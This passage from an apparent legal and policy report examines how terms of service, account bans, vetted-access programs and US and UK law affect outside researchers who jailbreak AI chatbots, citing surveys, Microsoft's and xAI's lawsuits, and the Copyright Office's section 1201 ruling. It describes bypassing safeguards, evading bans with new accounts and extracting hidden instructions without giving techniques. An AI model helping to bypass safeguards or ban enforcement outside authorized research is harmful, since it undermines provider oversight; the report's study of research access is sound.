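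Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, except in the case of the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made new accounts hard to open. But Southen's findings exposed Midjourney to possible copyright claims, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat someone who measures refusals. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax". They don't count how many researchers tested each system or how many lost their accounts, so readers can't calculate the risk of a ban from their paper.

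The paper bases its account of the chilling effect on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Many researchers waited for someone else to go first, then copied that person's methods. Some chose milder subjects, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Others told only a few close contacts what they had found, which made the work harder to reproduce.

These accounts could understate the problem because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, they had heard from people who chose to do safety research, not from those who were deterred altogether. The accounts could also overstate it, because Longpre and colleagues were arguing for a safe harbor, and people who want a rule changed tend to remember the harm it has done.

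At least four of the seven companies have since changed rules that matter to testers. Anthropic now hears appeals. Anthropic and Google can also make exceptions to their rules, as can Meta for its hosted models. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, but its current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". Researchers have more ways to ask for permission than they did in 2024, but none of the four usage policies gives outsiders a general right to jailbreak a model for research.

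In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. The brief relies on the same assessment as the 2024 paper, and all six of its authors had worked on that paper, so it isn't a second, independent measurement. It also reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. The letter is good evidence of widespread concern, but it doesn't show how many studies the terms prevented.

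More recently, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) investigated whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they gradually come to agree with a patient's mistaken beliefs. Their study, *Testing the Black Box*, involved no jailbreaking. They created simulated patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, but terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted their large-scale tests. A developer API would have been easier to use, but it might lack the memory, location signals and safety layers of the product that patients use. The researchers argue that "no reliable permission pathway exists" for such work.

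The group doesn't report that any provider punished them, and access was only one of the five barriers they describe. Providers also didn't disclose which facts about a user influence an answer, and they changed their models without identifiable version numbers. With clear permission, the group could have tested at scale without fear, but they still wouldn't have known why two patients got different answers, and nobody could have repeated the experiment a month later.

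### Two measurements from software security

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, convened a volunteer group in 2015 to study how people report software flaws. The group surveyed security researchers online and published the results in 2016 in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. About half of the 414 respondents lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 50 other countries.

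Asked to choose any number of seven reasons for hesitating to report a flaw, 60% of respondents chose fear of legal threats. The question was about reporting flaws they had already found, so the figure doesn't show how many avoided testing. Most of those who chose legal threats evidently still reported flaws, since 92% of all respondents generally worked with the vendor or an intermediary to disclose them and only 4% typically kept them secret. The group publicized the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected to hear mainly from people with disclosure experience, so anyone who had left the field out of fear was unlikely to take part.

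A year later, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues used a more direct method in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They chose 75 companies that sold consumer technology, such as printers, tablets and smart home devices, and picked one popular product from each. Four established security experts, two professors (one senior, one junior) and two independent researchers (one American, one European), then emailed the companies for permission to test these products. If a company didn't answer, three of the four followed up with a letter to its legal department.

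Only 36 companies replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten began a conversation that didn't lead to a decision. The team ended the other six exchanges, usually because the company insisted on a phone call, which the experiment didn't allow. The team also excluded 16 companies that didn't reply and might never have received the request. Among the remaining 53, the professors got permission from 13 of 33 companies (39%) and the independent researchers from 2 of 20 (10%).

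The difference is statistically significant, but affiliation may not explain all of it. The experiment used only four people, so their personal reputations could have mattered. Companies that already had a public policy on vulnerability reports also seemed more willing to agree, and the professors contacted 15 of these while the independent researchers contacted three.

Of the 15 companies that gave permission, only two imposed no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published findings, and two required the researcher to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher who asked first could therefore end up with less freedom to publish than one who never asked. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to help with the experiment and then withdrew, and two of the three feared retaliation from companies that they dealt with regularly or that funded some of their projects.

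Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. They invited 1,369 and got 110 usable responses. The invitation mentioned only "challenges", and the survey listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of data or computing power. The survey was therefore less likely than the NTIA's to attract people with a legal grievance or to lead respondents toward an answer.

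More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a particular target. About half had feared legal action at some point, and about a quarter of all respondents had dropped or changed a project because of that fear. The fear had some basis, since 22% had received legal threats and two respondents had been defendants in court. Some published anonymously to protect themselves, and one "sat on a vuln for a decade". Only 8% of those invited gave usable answers, so the true shares could be much higher or lower.

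*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a more recent survey, suggests that fear may affect which projects people start more than which findings they withdraw. Its respondents were 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who chose to take part. Of these, 44% said fear of threats, whether from criminals or companies, had affected their work, but 63% of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change what they had produced.

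These percentages can't be assumed to apply to AI research. A security researcher can often buy a device and test it at home, where the manufacturer may not notice until the report arrives. Someone who studies a hosted chatbot needs an account, which the provider can close at any time without going to court. The surveys measured fear of legal action, but a chatbot tester may worry more about a ban. Their most useful finding for AI is that many people who fear legal action keep working anyway, while a substantial minority avoid certain targets.

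### Published jailbreaks and the studies nobody wrote

It is unclear how strong the chilling effect is, because researchers publish so many jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers on ways to defeat safeguards, and several members of their group had written such papers under their own names. This work has continued. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 26 proprietary and 46 open-weight models, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that run on both kinds of model. Public cases of punishment, such as Southen's, are few by comparison.

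This is strong evidence that the bans haven't stopped jailbreak research, but much weaker evidence that they haven't reduced it. In the invented example of the provider's choice, uncertainty deterred 60 of 200 researchers, but outsiders would still have seen 140 studies and might have concluded that the field was thriving. Some published tests also didn't depend on the provider tolerating a violation, because the provider had authorized them or because they used plain requests that didn't bypass any safeguards.

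The published work also doesn't show whether an unknown tester could safely do the same. Established laboratories probably have a better chance of keeping their accounts or getting them back. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that companies treated professors better partly because universities have their own lawyers and because threatening a university looks bad. Personal contacts may matter too. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to join its research programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. A well-known professor banned by an automated system can perhaps email someone on the safety team, while a student at a small university has only the appeal form.

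But established researchers also have more to lose, because they may need the same account for several projects or rely on the company for funding. Their institutions may not support them either. Some respondents told Doe and Whittaker that their employers had decided to withdraw findings to avoid a lawsuit. An unknown tester with a $20 account can take risks that a university department would not, at least until the provider blocks the tester's credit card as well as the account.

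Testers can rely on tolerance most when they have a reputation and little need for any particular account. Pliny the Liberator, whose account OpenAI reinstated, may be in that position, but few university researchers are.

### Vetted access from application to revocation

A researcher can apply for vetted access instead of relying on a provider's tolerance. Vetted access lets approved users do what the provider blocks or forbids for everyone else. OpenAI launched such a program for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

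An organization first completes a form that identifies it, names a contact person and describes the intended professional use. The contact must then verify their identity with a government-issued document. OpenAI can ask for more information before and after it grants access. Individuals apply through a separate form.

OpenAI then decides whether to approve the request. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from June 2026, lists the factors it considers: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". At that time, OpenAI offered two levels above ordinary access. The first loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.5 for most defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking software repairs. The second gave some users GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialized tasks such as authorized break-in tests. Some requests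 were still refused at both levels.

Approved organizations accept additional duties. They may use the access only for defensive and authorized work, on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share it with outsiders. They must tell OpenAI if the information in their application changes. If someone uses an organization's credentials in breach of the program's terms and a third party makes a claim, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

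OpenAI can end the arrangement at its "sole discretion". It may suspend or terminate access without a refund, demand more documents, or impose new conditions. The program's addendum to the contract doesn't provide for an appeal.

This permission is useful to a security team that wants to use a model to examine the team's own software. It is much less useful to a university researcher who wants to test how well the model refuses dangerous requests, because the program covers using the model but apparently not attacking its safeguards. The researcher doesn't own the model, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, including the ban on unsolicited safety testing, still apply. The researcher would need one of OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions or another program.

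Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability and gave it to chosen organizations so that they could secure their software. Here too, the purpose is to protect other systems, not to let outsiders evaluate the model.

Microsoft's gifts to university laboratories can pay for tests, but they don't by themselves authorize anyone to break another company's usage policy. The gifts are part of its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts that Siva Kumar (2026) announced on July 27 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports unrestricted gifts to 18 laboratories on six continents. The University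 of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group. Gifts of that size to all 18 laboratories would total $450,000.

Providers often can't tell researchers from abusers by reading their prompts. With vetted access, a provider knows who is behind an account and what they plan to do, so it can permit work that would be too risky to allow for everyone. In the deterrence condition, approval also lowers the researcher's believed chance of punishment for anything within its scope.

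But the provider decides who may examine its product and can reverse that decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors who need access to a developer's future models may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that access, though it doesn't count cases in which assessors gave way. Established fields of auditing reduce the same pressure with mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators. Unlike four companies in the 2017 experiment, OpenAI doesn't ask for editorial control in its addendum, but a researcher whose access depends on OpenAI's discretion might still hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

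Microsoft's gifts pose less of a threat to independence because they come without conditions and because $25,000 is too little for most laboratories to depend on. A laboratory that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to criticize Microsoft.

Programs also influence which questions people study. If a provider offers access for cybersecurity and nothing similar for health advice, more researchers will study cybersecurity, even if outsiders are needed more elsewhere. Gorijavolu and colleagues needed permission to run many automated conversations with an ordinary consumer product, not a model with fewer safeguards. Microsoft lets the laboratories choose their subjects. Of the two American recipients, NYU's group studies the longer-term dangers of highly capable systems, and the one in Washington studies sociotechnical safety.

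Representation is harder to improve through an application form. Identity checks exclude testers who work under a pseudonym, as Pliny does, and a criterion such as strengthening the cybersecurity ecosystem favors organizations that already have a record. Microsoft argues that finding many of the most serious failures takes expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team has. It chose 18 laboratories on six continents, which fits that argument, but all of them belong to universities. An established group such as NYU's was probably already more likely to be tolerated than the independent researchers whom most companies ignored in 2017. To reduce this favoritism, Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbor in which trusted universities and nonprofits can approve researchers.

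### Moving to open-weight models

Researchers don't have to rely on a company's tolerance or apply for access if they test a model whose weights they can download. Longpre and colleagues report that most of the research they knew of in early 2024 focused on Meta's Llama models or on OpenAI's. They attribute Llama's popularity partly to researchers being able to test it on their own machines without risking a ban.

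This is the most direct evidence that enforcement influences the choice of model, but it is the group's impression rather than a count. It also doesn't show researchers switching from one kind of model to the other. They have other good reasons to prefer open weights, which let them inspect a model's internals and keep using the same version for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open-weight models are easier to study for safety, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that outsiders have more difficulty finding flaws in closed ones. Both would be true even if every provider allowed jailbreaking.

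Growth in the number of open models doesn't settle the question either, because counts of uploaded models don't show what safety researchers tested. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that the number of generative AI model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024.

A better test would compare how often researchers use open-weight models for different topics. If fear of bans pushes researchers toward these models, they should use them most often for the topics most likely to get an account closed, such as weapons, and less often for harmless ones, such as politeness. The difference should also grow after a widely reported ban. If researchers mainly want to inspect the model's internals, the topic should matter much less.

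Researchers who study open models can't assume that their results apply to the hosted models that most people use. In the comparison of 72 models as controllers of a robotic health attendant, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. But one proprietary model, an old version of GPT-3.5, had a rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open models. In the evaluation of AI agents, OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was likewise much less safe than any of the proprietary models.

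Open models also trail the most capable closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 12 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) at about a year. A researcher limited to open weights would therefore study dangerous new abilities only after the public had begun using them in hosted products. Those products also include safety classifiers and other layers that a downloaded model lacks, so a jailbreak that works on the downloaded model may fail against the hosted service.

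Some flaws appear in both open and closed models, and a researcher can look for them first in an open model without risking an account. But someone still has to test ChatGPT or Claude to find out whether it has the same flaw, under the same terms the researcher was trying to avoid.

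## What the law can do to a user who breaks the terms

A provider can close a user's account or sue the user, and prosecutors can bring charges over some kinds of misuse. Suppose a tester in the United States opens an ordinary paid account with a chatbot company, accepts terms that forbid bypassing safeguards, sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts and publishes the results. The tester uses their own login, harms nobody and never asks permission. The company could bring four main claims, all of them weak.

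| Claim | What the company must show | What it could win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A valid contract, a breach and a resulting loss | Compensation, perhaps a court order | Very little measurable loss |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorization or beyond it, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 | Compensation, a court order | The tester had permission to use the chatbot |
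| Trespass to chattels | Interference that harmed the company's computers | Compensation, a court order | Prompts don't damage servers |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Circumvention of a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Actual losses, or $200 to $2,500 per act | A safeguard probably isn't such a measure |

### Breach of contract

The tester almost certainly has a contract with the company. Henderson and Lemley, who are generally skeptical of AI terms, concede that American courts require very little of an online contract. Courts enforce terms that a user clicks to accept. They are less consistent when a notice near the sign-in button says that terms apply, which is how ChatGPT presented its terms when the two wrote. Courts usually refuse to enforce terms that a site only links to.

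The breach is also easy to prove, since the tester has published it, but the company may struggle to show a loss large enough to justify suing. If staff spent ten hours on the case at $100 an hour, the company might claim $1,000. A lawsuit costs far more than that, and each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers. The company could also claim for damage to its reputation, but a judge may be reluctant to make the tester pay for damage caused by accurate findings about the company's own product.

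A court order forbidding further jailbreaks would be of limited use against someone whose account the company can close. It would be more useful against someone who keeps returning under new names, because disobeying the order can lead to fines or jail.

Copyright law offers stronger remedies, but the company probably doesn't own a copyright in anything the tester copied. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's answers generally lack the human author that American copyright requires, and that its weights come from a largely automated process. Copyright may protect the code that runs the model, but a tester who types prompts doesn't copy that code.

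### Copyright preemption

The lack of a copyright also creates a problem for the contract claim. US contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that duplicate or undermine it, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption can defeat a claim even when copyright doesn't protect the material, because Congress left some material unprotected so that everyone could use it.

Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a claim for breach of terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to a copyright, so copyright law rarely preempts one. Many courts follow that decision. The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, in a case where the lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the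 court held that its contract claim merely tried to control copying, which copyright law already governs. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected similar claims by X against a company that had collected public posts from its site. He objected that X was using mass-market terms to build a "private copyright system" over material it didn't own.

Henderson and Lemley think clauses against training rival models are the most vulnerable to this argument, because they control what people do with text the provider doesn't own. Terms against harmful uses, such as impersonation or disinformation, are more likely to survive it because they protect privacy or public safety. A circumvention clause seems closer to the second kind, since it restricts how a person may prompt the model, not what they may copy. Preemption would therefore help a company that distilled Claude more than it would help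 the tester. The tester could argue preemption more easily against a claim under OpenAI's separate ban on automatically extracting answers, which resembles the rule against collecting posts in the X case.

Providers have another reason not to bring such cases, since they face lawsuits for collecting training data from websites, possibly in breach of those sites' terms. A provider that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly would help the plaintiffs in those lawsuits. If it lost, it would strengthen a doctrine that protects it as a defendant but weakens its own contracts.

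Henderson and Lemley's case is therefore strongest against bans on competition. For a ban on jailbreaking, preemption law is too unsettled for a tester to rely on, and a better defense is that the company lost little. Henderson and Lemley also openly prefer weak terms. They argue that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI are unlawful, partly because private bans discourage good-faith research.

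### Unauthorized access and trespass

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, or who "exceed authorized access", and obtain information. Prosecutors can enforce it, and so can private companies that have suffered a loss. For years many courts let website owners use it against visitors who had only broken the site's terms.

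The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that his job allowed him to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not by using a permitted part for a forbidden reason. The tester seems to be in the sergeant's position, because they sent prompts to a chatbot that the company had invited them to use.

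The company could reply that its safeguards put part of the model off limits and that the jailbreak let the tester into it. Some scholars have argued that this could sometimes support liability. Henderson and Lemley call it a stretch, because the tester has only asked a question that the model answered, without stealing a password or breaking any code. They seem right about prompts typed into a chat window. But the Supreme Court expressly left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can put part of a computer off limits, and a future court could give weight to an explicit ban.

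The tester's risk increases if they open a new account after the company closes the first. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a website's terms doesn't violate the CFAA by itself, but that continuing to use the site after the owner has expressly revoked permission can. Power Ventures had kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A ban notice from an AI provider could have the same effect as that letter, so opening a replacement account may carry more legal risk than all 1,000 jailbreaks. The company would still have to show a sufficient loss, and $1,000 of staff time is well below the usual $5,000 threshold.

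Trespass to chattels is an older claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In the 1990s some courts applied it to people who collected data from websites. The California Supreme Court limited it in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee who sent critical emails to Intel's staff. Intel complained that the emails distracted its workers, but the court required harm to the computers themselves or to Intel's legal interest in them. A thousand prompts wouldn't slow a large provider's servers, but millions might. Alsup later let X proceed with an amended trespass claim because X alleged that automated collection had caused server failures. Henderson and Lemley add that the law outside California is less clear.

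### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges under the CFAA. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told them not to charge good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of system or its users. The policy also ruled out charges based only on a breach of ordinary website terms, such as using a false name on a social network that forbids it.

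The tester probably benefits from both parts. A jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot looks like a security flaw, but it is harder to describe a chatbot that gives women and men different medical advice that way, although researchers may need to break the same terms to discover this. The Justice Department was at least sympathetic to AI research. Its computer crime section wrote to the US Copyright Office in April 2024, and Henderson and Lemley count the department among those who called for an exemption from section 1201.

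The policy only describes how federal prosecutors will use their discretion. It gives defendants no enforceable rights, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, or companies that want to sue. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't acting in good faith, whatever they call themselves. In effect, the department tolerates some conduct that may be illegal, but it puts its conditions in writing.

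### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A successful plaintiff can choose an award of $200 to $2,500 for each act instead of proving its losses. If a court held that Section 1201 covers jailbreaks and counted each of the tester's 1,000 prompts as an act of circumvention, the award would be between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

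Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers requested one for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased or sexually explicit output, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reports. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of the Office's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

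The U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning was better for researchers than its result. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sorts safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. It concludes that none of them controls access in the legal sense, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through in ordinary use.

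The Office also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents anything. On the evidence it had, the system processes such a prompt like any other, and the tester gets into trouble because of how the company interprets its terms. In the Office's view, opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban isn't circumvention either. That view applies only to section 1201, so it wouldn't protect the tester from a CFAA claim over the new account.

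The Office found too little evidence that section 1201 itself had deterred anyone. In one study of jailbreaks, researchers cut back tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspensions. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, completed the project by opening two more accounts, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over them. The Office also examined the 2024 safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues and found no specific example of a study abandoned because of section 1201.

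This criticism is partly fair. Bans and rate limits explain those cases, and an exemption wouldn't have prevented either, because it would only have removed liability under section 1201. But it is hard to prove that a legal risk prevented a study when the researchers also faced a ban for the same conduct. The Office also worried that granting an exemption might suggest that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

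The Copyright Office's reading of the law doesn't bind the courts, and the NTIA, which advises the Office on exemptions from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, disagreed with part of it. The NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. It supported an exemption and gave more weight than the Office did to academics who said the law had discouraged their research.

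For the next round of rulemaking, the U.S. Copyright Office set a petition deadline of August 24, 2026, and on October 28 it issued its notice of proposed rulemaking, which normally opens public comment on the proposed exemptions. Current exemptions that the Office renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Until the round ends, the tester has the Office's favorable interpretation but no exemption.

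### The suits that providers have brought

Microsoft had already sued over bypassed safeguards when Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, Microsoft filed a complaint in Virginia on December 19, 2024, accusing ten people of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group then resold access, with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities.

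eWeek's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI* reports that the court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which led to the seizure of a website central to the operation.

The case contradicts Henderson and Lemley less than it seems to. Microsoft was hosting another company's models, and it said the group broke its terms of use, but its complaint doesn't include a claim for breach of contract. It relies on the CFAA, section 1201, trespass, racketeering and trademark law, and interference with business relationships. The stolen credentials make the hacking claim far stronger than it would be against the tester, who logged in with their own account. They may also help the section 1201 claim, since a stolen credential gets someone past a control that actually keeps outsiders out. Still, Microsoft persuaded a court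 to act against people who bypassed a model's safeguards, so a provider with the right facts doesn't need its terms to be enforceable.

On July 14, 2026, xAI, now SpaceXSI, sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and minors into sexual images. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reports that xAI alleged a breach of its terms of service and asked for damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. CNN's Maruf adds that the complaint accuses him of opening multiple accounts and entering misleading prompts, which would explain why xAI sought a court order instead of relying on a ban.

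xAI, a model creator, is suing for breach of its own terms and seeking both of the remedies that Henderson and Lemley mentioned. In *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the case as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, while Brittain more cautiously calls it one of the first. Filing a complaint doesn't show that the terms are enforceable, and xAI chose a defendant few judges would sympathize with.

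The complaint also addresses the problem of proving a loss. xAI faces lawsuits from people whose images Grok altered, and it argues that the man must cover what his victims' claims cost it, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The argument relies on an indemnification clause, in which the user promises to pay the company's costs if the user's conduct gets it sued. Such a clause could leave a user owing an enormous sum even if the breach itself caused the company almost no loss. A careful tester faces little risk from the clause unless other people get hurt. But if someone used a jailbreak the tester had published to harm a third person, and that person sued the provider, the provider might try to recover its costs from the tester. The tester would respond that the person who misused the jailbreak caused the harm.

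xAI also said in its complaint that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. Even among people it punishes, then, a lawsuit is extraordinarily rare. The company has used its terms against a user in another way as well. After the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued it in New York over sexual images that she said Grok had made of her, xAI sued her in Texas for breaching the clause that specifies where users may sue. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court to dismiss the case. A tester who sued over a ban could face the same tactic.

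### Whether years of tolerance give the tester a defense

Suppose a tester has published jailbreaks of a company's chatbot every year since 2023. The company's researchers have cited the papers, and the tester's account has stayed open. If the company now sues for breach of contract, the tester will want to argue that the company accepted the practice long ago.

One possible defense is waiver, which means giving up a known right. A company can waive a right in writing or through its conduct, but the conduct has to show clearly that the company meant to waive it. Leaving the tester's account open is weak evidence of that intent if nobody at the company connected the account to the papers. Selective enforcement alone is a poor defense, because contract law doesn't generally require a company to treat all its customers alike.

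The terms may also contain a no-waiver clause, as OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's do, to keep past leniency from counting against the company. Courts in many states accept that a company can waive even this clause, but the clause makes waiver harder for a tester to prove. In *Shields v. Bradberry* (2017), a landlord had repeatedly accepted late rent under a lease that said accepting it would not waive the landlord's rights. The Texas Supreme Court held that the landlord could not waive that clause by doing exactly what it described. By the same reasoning, years of not enforcing a jailbreaking ban wouldn't waive a clause that says non-enforcement is not a waiver.

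Estoppel is more promising if someone at the company has indicated that the conduct is acceptable. It prevents a party from going back on a statement or clear signal that another person reasonably relied on to their detriment. An email from the safety team telling the tester to carry on would be good evidence, especially if the tester then spent six months on a study. A general post thanking jailbreakers would be weaker. SpaceXSI's contract excludes staff statements, which would make relying on them look less reasonable.

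The behavior of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shows how limited this defense can be. According to Techdirt, Musk responded "perfect" when Grok edited an image to show him in a bikini, while users were undressing other people in images with the same tool. He later warned that people who misused Grok would face consequences. A user might argue that the joke encouraged them, but Musk could consent only to a picture of himself, and nobody could reasonably take the joke as permission to make sexual images of a child.

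Past tolerance may help the tester more in smaller ways. If a term is ambiguous, as OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" arguably is, a court can interpret it by looking at how the parties behaved under it. A company that ignored jailbreaks for three years would also struggle to convince a judge that it urgently needed an order to stop them. But past tolerance doesn't oblige the company to keep serving the tester. Even a successful estoppel defense would usually protect only what the tester did before the company gave clear notice that its tolerance had ended.

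### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

A tester in London faces a broader hacking law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to show any damage or dishonest motive, and the Act has no defense for good-faith research.

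British courts have also interpreted authorization differently. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that permission to see some customers' accounts didn't extend to others that the employee could open on the same system. The American sergeant in *Van Buren* had his conviction overturned because he was allowed into the whole database. British courts ask whether the owner consented to that kind of access, so a written rule can matter even where no technical barrier exists.

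It is still unclear whether the offense covers jailbreaking. A prosecutor would have to argue that the forbidden answer is data to which the tester gained access, although the model may have composed it on the spot. The requirement of knowledge also helps a tester who had good reason to think that the provider didn't mind, so the provider's tolerance may help the defense more here than in an American contract case. But the tester clicked to accept terms that forbade jailbreaking, which makes it harder to claim ignorance.

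British security researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defense, and the government began reviewing the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. A statutory defense would be more secure than the American charging policy, because ministers couldn't withdraw it without Parliament. It might still leave AI testers uncertain if its wording covered vulnerabilities in computer systems but not harmful or biased answers. It also wouldn't stop a provider from closing a tester's account.

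### Tests that a provider cannot authorize

The provider's permission would solve all of the tester's problems described so far, but it can't make a test legal when a statute forbids it. The clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery. US federal law forbids possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that look indistinguishable from photographs of a real child and ones altered to show an identifiable child. The law has no general exception for red teaming. A narrow defense covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it wouldn't protect a program of deliberate testing. Courts are still working out how far the Constitution protects images of wholly fictional children, so testing that produces them is also legally risky.

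Only legislators can make it legal to test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to do this testing. It would remain a crime for everyone else.

Other tests need permission from a third party. A provider can let a tester ask its model for attack code, but it can't let them run the code against a hospital's computers. Henderson and Lemley note that using a model's output to break into another site might well violate the CFAA, even though getting the output doesn't. Likewise, a researcher who wants to test whether an image generator will undress an adult needs that adult's consent. The UK made creating such images without consent a crime in 2025, and the US Take It Down Act of the same year made publishing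 them a crime.

These laws make even refusal testing risky in the most serious cases. A tester who asks a model for an illegal image may have committed a crime if the safeguard fails, although a failure is an even more important result than a refusal.

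## How unenforced terms affect the provider's own liability

Providers rarely sue users for breaking their terms, but the terms can still help providers when they are sued. Suppose a user bypasses a chatbot's safeguards and is badly hurt following its dangerous advice. In an American court, the user would probably claim that the company was negligent or that the chatbot was a defective product. The company could reply that it had forbidden what the user did, even if it had never banned anyone for it.

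If the user misused the product in a way the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen, the company may escape liability altogether. This is hard to prove under California's standard jury instructions, which require the misuse to be so extraordinary that it counts as the sole cause of the harm. Under comparative fault, a more modest defense, the jury reduces the award by the user's share of the blame. If the loss was $10 million and the jury found the user 30% at fault and the company 70%, the company would pay $7 million.

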